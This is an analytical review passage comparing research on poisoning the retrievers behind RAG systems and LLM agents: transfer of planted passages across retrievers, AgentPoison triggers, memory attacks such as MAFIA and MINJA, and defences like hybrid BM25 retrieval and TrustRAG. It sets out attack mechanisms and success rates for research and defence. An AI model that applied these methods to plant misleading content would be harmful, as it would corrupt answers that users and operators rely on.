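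### Crowded embeddings

Cosine similarity removes the advantage of longer embeddings, but cosine retrievers still differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif link this to how widely a model spreads its embeddings. In some models, even unrelated texts have embeddings that point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. If a model spread 768-dimensional embeddings evenly, the cosine between two random texts would typically be within about 0.04 of zero.

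Crowding should help an attacker who aims at the average query. Suppose an attacker targets n queries and any two of them have a cosine of c. A passage placed exactly at their average has a cosine with each of

√[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

Suppose the embeddings of 100 queries all have cosine similarity c with one another. A single passage can then have a similarity of at most 0.10 with every query if c is 0, but 0.84 if c is 0.7, so one passage can be close to all the queries when they are close to each other.

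However, the genuine passages are also closer to the query. In two E5 examples from Ben-Tov and Sharif, the best genuine passages had cosines of 0.91 and 0.86 with their queries, so a planted passage at 0.84 would rank below both. Crowding helps the attacker only if it raises the planted passage's score more than it raises the scores of competing passages.

The results fit this explanation only roughly. Before optimisation, the toxic statements in Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-query test were unrelated to the queries, so their similarity to the queries roughly indicates how crowded each model's embedding space is.

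| Cosine retriever | Average cosine of a query and an unrelated statement | Topic-level attack success |
|---|---|---|
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 26.5% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 37.9% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 79.0% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 45.0% |
| E5 | 0.69 | 70.4% |

The two least crowded models were the hardest to attack, but Arctic was easier to attack than E5 despite being far less crowded.

Li and colleagues looked for the same link between crowding and poisoning in seven newer retrievers, leaving out Contriever because its long vectors would distort the result. On MS MARCO, the correlation was 0.91, but it is fragile because the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time with four of the seven. They report no significant correlation on Natural Questions or HotpotQA. Crowding more consistently predicted trouble with misspelled queries and with queries in which a synonym replaced a word.

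To test whether crowding causes these problems, Li and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model on MS MARCO with a penalty for embeddings that point in similar directions. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the average cosine between documents fell from 0.80 to 0.14, while accuracy stayed at 35.5. Spreading the embeddings apart brought no consistent gain on queries that were misspelled, paraphrased, or altered by swapping words, substituting synonyms or removing stopwords (common words such as "the").

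This result weakens the idea that crowding itself makes a retriever unstable, at least for reworded queries. It doesn't settle whether crowding makes poisoning easier, because Li and colleagues didn't attack the retrained model. A misspelling moves one query a little, while a planted passage has to come close to many queries at once, and the formula above gives a reason to expect crowding to help with that. Running the attack on the model before and after the extra training would test this explanation.

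### Size and training

Larger models in the Qwen3-Embedding family mostly resist poisoning better, and they also handle some query changes better. On Natural Questions, a misspelling lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 17.4% and the largest model's by 10.1%.

Across model families, a retriever's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to attack. MiniLM has 23 million parameters, far fewer than any other retriever in Ben-Tov and Sharif's main test, yet only aMPNet was harder to attack. Linq and GTE both have about 7 billion parameters, but on HotpotQA the attack succeeded for 43.8% of questions with Linq and for none with GTE.

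Training seems to matter more. ReasonEmbed and the largest Qwen3-Embedding model both start from a Qwen3 language model, have 8 billion parameters, produce embeddings of the same length in the same way, and use cosine similarity. Yet on MS MARCO the attack succeeded for 10.1% of queries with ReasonEmbed and 0.3% with Qwen3-Embedding. The most obvious remaining difference is how their developers trained them to retrieve.

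It is harder to identify which part of the training makes the difference. Zhang and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards similarity to relevant texts but includes no penalty for similarity to planted ones. That may explain why all three retrievers they tested were vulnerable, but retrievers trained with this objective differ widely in robustness. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that retrievers are easier to attack when the queries are unlike those in their training data. That would fit the results for Contriever, the only one of their nine models whose developers didn't train it on MS MARCO.

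GTE would be the most useful model to understand, but its developers haven't published the details of its training. Unlike in most retrievers built on large language models, its representation of each token depends on the words after it as well as those before. Li and colleagues made the same change to the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model and saw no consistent improvement in robustness. They note that the change may need far more training than they could do.

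### What a study using only Contriever can show

Two models are called Contriever. The original was trained without labelled pairs and scores 20.6 on MS MARCO. Its developers then trained a second version on MS MARCO, and this version scores 40.7. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the second version Contriever-MS, but Li and colleagues list it simply as Contriever. A study that uses the original can't justify that choice by accuracy, since even the tiny MiniLM scores 36.5.

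The extra training doubled accuracy on MS MARCO but did not make the model safe. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, 50 planted passages succeeded for 99.4% of Natural Questions queries with the original model and 95.4% with the further-trained model. Zhong and colleagues had reported that a single passage succeeded for only 0.5% of queries with the further-trained model, which would suggest that the training had almost solved the problem. The later team ran the same code and got 48.4%, and they suspect a typing error in the earlier paper.

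Both versions are vulnerable even to an attacker who has seen no queries. The same team wrote passages aimed at the average text in the store instead of the average query. On ArguAna, which has 8,674 texts, planting 0.01% means adding one passage, which reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries. The same method had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

A success rate measured on Contriever with the dot product is therefore close to a worst case for attacks that use gradients to reach many queries. Such a test shows that the attack is possible and can help researchers study what a language model does after reading a planted text. It is very weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed with GTE or Qwen3-Embedding. Studies that run Contriever with cosine similarity, as Zhang and colleagues do by default, avoid the problem of long vectors, but they don't test the set-up its developers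 trained.

Testing on Contriever alone can even lead to the wrong conclusion about which of two attacks is better. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test with one known query, copying beat Zhong and colleagues' gradient method 96% to 49% on the original Contriever but lost 33% to 100% on MiniLM.

Results on Contriever don't seem to overstate the danger to newer models, at least for attacks that copy the question. Contriever's figure of 96% is close to the 100% for the small Qwen3-Embedding model, even though the two differ in age, accuracy and similarity measure.

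## Whether a result for one retriever holds for another

Both the planted text and the method that produced it can work on more than one retriever. Planted text is said to transfer if it works on a retriever it wasn't built for, which matters most to an attacker who doesn't know which retriever the victim uses. An operator who reads about an attack on Contriever but runs a different model also has reason to care whether the method works on that model, because an attacker could use it to rebuild the text.

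An attack's success rate can differ greatly between retrievers. Li and colleagues rebuilt the same gradient attack for each of eight dense retrievers, and its texts reached the top 20 results for between 0% and 99.5% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the retriever. Texts built for one retriever almost never worked on another.

### Opposite findings on transfer

Li and colleagues measured transfer by planting the 50 passages they had optimised for each retriever in the stores of the other seven. They tested all 56 pairs of retrievers on three question sets with millions of passages each. In every case, the planted passages reached the top 20 for fewer than 1% of the questions, even when the target was Contriever. Passages built for Contriever itself succeed for 89% to 99% of questions.

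Chen and colleagues report the opposite for AgentPoison. They optimised triggers for five dense retrievers (DPR, ANCE, BGE, REALM and ORQA), then tried each trigger on the other four and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, whose weights they could not access. They describe transfer as high on all three agents and better between retrievers with similar training. They show the rates as heat maps and give no average.

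Their explanation is that a query which the trigger makes unusual for one retriever is probably also unusual for others trained on similar data. Transfer may be easier with the driving agent, since both retrievers in its main results were trained on that agent's own data. Ada-002 is a harder test because OpenAI trained it separately.

Two differences between the attacks could explain the conflict. AgentPoison puts the same trigger in the query and in the planted record, while Li and colleagues leave the user's query unchanged. AgentPoison's stores are also much smaller, with about 700 to 23,000 entries.

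### What a shared trigger does

A simple model shows why the shared trigger should help on almost any retriever. Suppose the embedding of a text with a trigger is a mixture of two directions, s for the text's subject and u for the trigger. Both have length one and are at right angles, and w is the trigger's share:

E = √(1 − w) · s + √w · u

If the subjects of the query and the planted record have a cosine of c, the two texts have a cosine of

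(1 − w)c + w

An ordinary record has no trigger. If its subject has a cosine of c′ with the query's subject, its cosine with the whole query is only

√(1 − w) · c′

When w is 0.5, a planted record on a completely unrelated subject scores 0.50, and an ordinary record needs a c′ above 0.71 to outrank it. When w is 0.1, the unrelated planted record scores 0.10 and ranks below almost any relevant record. The attack therefore transfers if the new retriever also gives the trigger a large share of the embedding, whichever retriever the attacker used to find the trigger. Li and colleagues' passages don't have this advantage, because the query contains no trigger for them to match.

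Chen and colleagues' comparison with BadChain, an older attack, supports this account. A language model writes BadChain's trigger without reference to the retriever. With GPT-3.5 and a contrastively trained retriever, planted records still filled the results for 43.2% of queries on the driving agent and 49.4% on the question-answering agent. With AgentPoison's optimised triggers, the figures were 80.0% and 65.5%.

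A shared phrase is not always enough. On the health-records agent, BadChain's rate was 11.2% and AgentPoison's was 98.9%. Measuring how much of AgentPoison's transfer comes from its optimisation would require the rate for an unoptimised phrase on each of the same target retrievers.

The trigger also seems to work partly through its meaning. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the trigger in the query but kept the original wording in the planted records, those records still filled the results for 66.0% of queries on the driving agent and 85.1% on the health-records agent. Another retriever is more likely to respond to a shared meaning than to a quirk of one model's token embeddings.

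Li and colleagues' passages are much closer to such quirks. Those built against DIVER mix fragments of Chinese, Turkish, German and English in a single 50-token string. A BERT-type retriever with a different vocabulary would split that string into other tokens, so the string would probably have little effect on it. Vocabulary can't fully explain weak transfer, however, because an earlier study by three members of the team also found weak transfer among BERT-type retrievers.

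Another likely reason that Contriever is immune to passages optimised against other retrievers is that its main weakness is to embeddings with large norms. The other seven retrievers use cosine similarity, which ignores the norm, so an attacker optimising against them has no reason to increase it. A passage optimised against Contriever likewise gains no advantage from its larger norm when used against those seven.

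### Passages written without a retriever

Store size is a poor explanation for the conflict. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted the same passages in the full Natural Questions and HotpotQA stores, which hold 2.7 and 5.2 million texts, and many of the passages ranked high on each of three retrievers.

Their attack plants five passages for each known question. Four support the false answer in different styles, such as different types of document and kinds of evidence, and the fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. The variety is meant to get past filters that look for clusters of similar texts. In the black-box version, each passage also gets its own wording of the question, and the attacker uses no scores or gradients from the retriever. The table averages results over both sets of 100 questions, and the success rates also average over three language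 models.

| | Contriever | ANCE | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages in the top five | 85.9% | 81.1% | 42.6% |
| Attack success, no defence | 85.5% | 84.5% | 61.8% |
| Attack success against TrustRAG | 23.7% | 21.5% | 13.0% |

DPR retrieved half as many planted passages as Contriever. One likely reason is that DPR encodes questions and passages with separate networks, so a question copied into a planted passage need not get the same embedding as the user's question. Another is that DPR was trained to give low scores to passages that share words with the question but lack the answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested neither explanation.

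When DPR replaced Contriever, attack success fell much less than retrieval of the planted passages did. Without a defence, it fell by only about a quarter, probably because two or three planted passages are often enough to change the answer. A researcher who measured only retrieval would have overestimated how much protection DPR gives.

These passages resemble the question in ordinary language, which every competent retriever is trained to detect, whereas Li and colleagues' passages are close to it only in one model's embeddings. This difference explains the conflicting results better than store size does, although no one has yet tested both kinds of passage in the same store with the same questions.

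### Attacks built on a surrogate model

An attacker who can't read the victim's weights may still optimise against a different model and hope the attack transfers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Someone Hid It!*, with Qwen1.5-4B as the surrogate and seven retrievers built on language models as victims. Their attacker knows neither the queries nor the other documents in the store, and wants to hide a document, whereas most attacks in this field try to get one retrieved.

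The attacker adds ten tokens to the end of the document. A language model first writes several queries that the document might answer. The attack then alternates between two steps. It changes the ten tokens to make the document less similar to those queries, then changes the queries to make them more similar to the document again. With d′ for the altered document, X for a text on the same topic and g for the surrogate, the aim is

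minimise over d′ the maximum over X of sim(g(d′), g(X))

The altered queries represent those of users whose wording the attacker can't predict. If even the closest altered query is now far from the document, an unseen query on the topic should be far from it too.

The table shows the share of relevant documents that reached the top 50, averaged over four subjects from the BRIGHT benchmark. The last column shows a baseline in which a language model was given the real query and asked to hide each document by adding text in the style of PoisonedRAG.

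| Retriever | Original documents | With the ten tokens | With text written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 43.7% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
| SFR-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 46.2% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | 45.9% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.2% |

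The ten tokens affected six of the retrievers, but most of the changes were small. The largest was in Qwen1.5-7B, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. Li, Cao and colleagues speculate that Qwen3-Embedding was barely affected because its developers had trained it to resist injected text, but they have no direct evidence.

Much of the attack's effect on Qwen1.5-7B depends on comparing the tokens' initial embeddings, which a model looks up before any processing, instead of the model's final output. When Li, Cao and colleagues used the final output, 43.4% of the relevant documents still reached the top 50 on Qwen1.5-7B, so nearly all the damage disappeared. On Jina and EmbeddingGemma, the choice made a difference of about one point or less. The two Qwen1.5 models may have similar initial embeddings, in which case the result would be little evidence of transfer to unrelated models.

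The last column is perhaps the most informative part of the table. The language model was meant to make the documents harder to find, but its text made them easier to find on all seven retrievers. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that language models tend to write relevant text even when asked not to. If so, relevant wording transferred to every retriever tested without any optimisation, as the passages in *Divide and Doubt* did.

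Hiding a document should also transfer more easily than promoting one. An attacker can hide a document by moving its embedding almost anywhere away from the topic, but promoting it requires placing the embedding near particular queries, which a small error in the surrogate can cause it to miss. Li, Cao and colleagues reversed their attack to promote one randomly chosen document for every economics query. The share of queries for which the document reached the top 50 rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%, which is as poor as the transfer in Li and colleagues' tests.

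They also offer a theorem on why hiding should transfer. It assumes that a good retriever scores texts on the same topic as at least ε more similar to each other than to most texts on other topics. If the surrogate places the altered document outside its topic, the victim's retriever should probably do the same. The argument's weak point is that it treats "outside the topic" as a property of the document itself. A string of odd tokens might put the document outside its topic for one model only, and experiments on transfer have to test whether this happens.

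An attack might do more damage with a better surrogate. Li, Cao and colleagues tested PRADA, an older attack, with the real queries and access to the victim's retriever, and trained its surrogate on a tenth of the data. The attack still lowered the figure for Qwen1.5-7B by only 1.7 points. This is weak evidence that imitating a retriever is harder than one might expect, because the training was light and PRADA was designed for smaller models.

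### Sparse, hybrid and character-based retrieval

The best comparison across types of retriever comes from MAFIA, the memory attack that adds a short factual remark to ordinary-looking queries. The attacker has no access to the retriever's weights, so the malicious records are plain text that any retriever might rank. Chen, Gao and colleagues measured how often MAFIA and MINJA each got at least one malicious record into the top four, averaged over nine pairs of patients.

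| Retriever | MAFIA | MINJA |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (E5) | 92.7% | 75.1% |
| BM25 | 46.7% | 20.7% |
| Dense and BM25, merged | 81.2% | 50.6% |
| Dense and patient matching, merged | 100% | 94.4% |
| Patient filter, then dense | 100% | 100% |
| Edit distance | 2.8% | 3.8% |

Hybrid retrieval, which combines BM25 with a dense retriever, made MINJA and MAFIA less successful but did not stop either attack. BM25 alone reduced their success more, though it can't match synonyms. Adding BM25 to the dense retriever reduced MINJA's success more than MAFIA's, so a comparison using only dense retrieval would have understated the gap between them.

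Hybrid retrieval should work far better against gradient-optimised passages, since BM25 never ranked Zhong and colleagues' passages in its top 20. Under the usual rank-merging formula with equal weights, a planted passage that ranks first by embedding but is missing from the keyword ranking falls below any genuine passage in the top 61 of both rankings, so five such passages would keep it out of the merged top five. An attacker could respond by adding likely keywords, so this calculation applies only to passages built for a purely dense system.

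The perfect scores for patient matching are less alarming than they look because Chen, Gao and colleagues removed all records about the targeted patients from the ordinary memory before the attack. A filter for the patient's number then found only malicious records, so the attack could hardly fail. In a hospital's real memory, genuine records about the same patient would also pass the filter and could take some of the four places.

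Edit distance defeats the attack because MAFIA's remark adds 29 characters to a question, and each one counts as an edit. The patient numbers in this test have at most five digits, so a genuine record with the same question about a different patient is at most five edits away. The agent in Sunil and colleagues' test also used edit distance, which helps to explain why MINJA did so badly there once the memory held a few legitimate records.

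Even among dense retrievers, results vary a good deal. For one pair of patients, MAFIA's records reached the top four for 90.3% of queries with E5, 84.5% with BGE, 75.7% with Nomic and 58.3% with MiniLM. E5's developers recommend putting a short label before each query and each stored text. Leaving the labels out lowered E5's figure to 84.5%, the same drop as replacing E5 with BGE, yet a results table might not mention whether they were used.

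The share of queries for which the agent used the wrong patient's data fell further than the retrieval rate did. The next table gives this share for the three pairs that Chen, Gao and colleagues also tested with MiniLM.

| Patient pair | MAFIA, E5 | MAFIA, MiniLM | MINJA, E5 | MINJA, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.8% | 12.6% | 60.2% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 23.3% | 61.2% | 12.6% |
| 8 | 63.1% | 40.2% | 66.0% | 18.5% |

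On pair 8, MINJA did slightly better than MAFIA with E5 but less than half as well with MiniLM. The number of malicious records retrieved probably matters. The top four retrieved records included an average of 2.6 from MAFIA with E5 and 0.8 with MiniLM, so with MiniLM the agent saw mostly genuine examples. Testing only with E5 would greatly overstate the danger of these memory attacks to an agent that runs MiniLM.

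### Late interaction, reranking and graphs

There is little evidence on late-interaction retrievers such as ColBERT. Zhong and colleagues had little success against ColBERT, but they used a gradient attack on unseen questions. Li and colleagues left late-interaction retrievers to future work. An attack that copies a known question might do much better, since the copy gives ColBERT a close match for every token of the query.

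A reranker affects hidden and promoted documents differently. A promoted document has to rank highly with both the retriever and the reranker, and the reranker pushed down most of the rewritten documents in Wei and colleagues' tests. A hidden document only has to miss the retriever's list of candidates, because the reranker scores only those candidates. Li, Cao and colleagues tested their ten tokens on two combinations of retriever and reranker, and the losses were small but the reranker did not undo them. Average nDCG@25, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 14.4 to 13.2 with BGE models and from 21.8 to 20.4 with EmbeddingGemma and a Qwen3 reranker.

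It is harder to judge whether results carry over to graph-based retrieval, in which a language model extracts people, things and relations from the stored texts and the search follows the links between them. A string of optimised tokens would probably give the model nothing to extract, but a fluent false claim could become a false link that affects the answers to many questions. Chen, Gao and colleagues did not test MAFIA on graph-based memory, which they say would need a separate threat model and a new version of the attack.

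Retrieving images along with text doesn't seem to make a system safer. Zhang and colleagues tested systems that retrieve image-text pairs and found them vulnerable too. The images and texts in a store often match only loosely, so an attacker can leave the image unchanged and use an ordinary text attack.

### Agents that decide when to search

Most of the systems above search once per request. Zhang and colleagues also took texts designed for such systems and planted them in six more complex ones, including systems that follow several lines of search, skip some searches or search repeatedly. The texts still worked in many of them, because the language model relied on whatever the system retrieved.

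The clearest exception was FLARE, which searches only when the language model seems unsure of what it is about to write. When it doesn't search, the model never reads the poisoned text and so can't be misled by it. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach as a promising defence, but it protects only questions that the model can already answer. Many operators add retrieval for questions it can't answer, such as those about a company's files or last week's news. A system like FLARE would have to search for those answers, and the planted text could then mislead the model.

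Agents also tend to word their own queries, which affects some attacks much more than others. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the queries on Natural Questions, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG stayed at 62%, and that of the first version of CorruptRAG rose from 89% to 96%. AgentPoison's fell from 99% to 48%, presumably because the paraphrase often changed or dropped the trigger. If an attack depends on an exact string, its success rate on the original queries is therefore a poor predictor of its success when the agent writes the query, even if the string works on many retrievers.

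Zhang and colleagues found that agents which retrieve past tasks from a memory remain highly vulnerable to both AgentPoison and slightly modified question-answering attacks. This makes sense because such agents usually search the memory using the user's request more or less as written, so the retrieval step is nearly the same as in a simple system, even though later steps may be complicated.

Results are more mixed for agents that search repeatedly. Letting an agent write its own queries and search several times weakened PoisonedRAG in Zou and colleagues' tests, but in Chang and colleagues' tests, the agents' rewording of queries barely affected the optimised triggers in planted emails.

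Repeated searching can help either side. If each search had a 10% chance of returning a planted text, and the chances were independent, five searches would return it at least once with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Real searches on one subject are not independent, so the true figure would usually be lower. The extra searches also retrieve more genuine evidence, which can make it harder to convince the agent of a false claim. This matters much less if the planted text contains an instruction, since the agent may need to read it only once.

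Results are also harder to transfer to agents that search the live web. The agents in the studies by Zou and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues searched fixed collections that already contained the planted text. On the web, an attacker first has to get a page into a commercial search engine's index and then outrank other pages there. A high success rate against a local copy of Contriever is almost no evidence that an attacker can do this. It is more informative about agents that download pages and then search their contents with embeddings, because the attacker's page then competes only with the pages the agent has already chosen to read.
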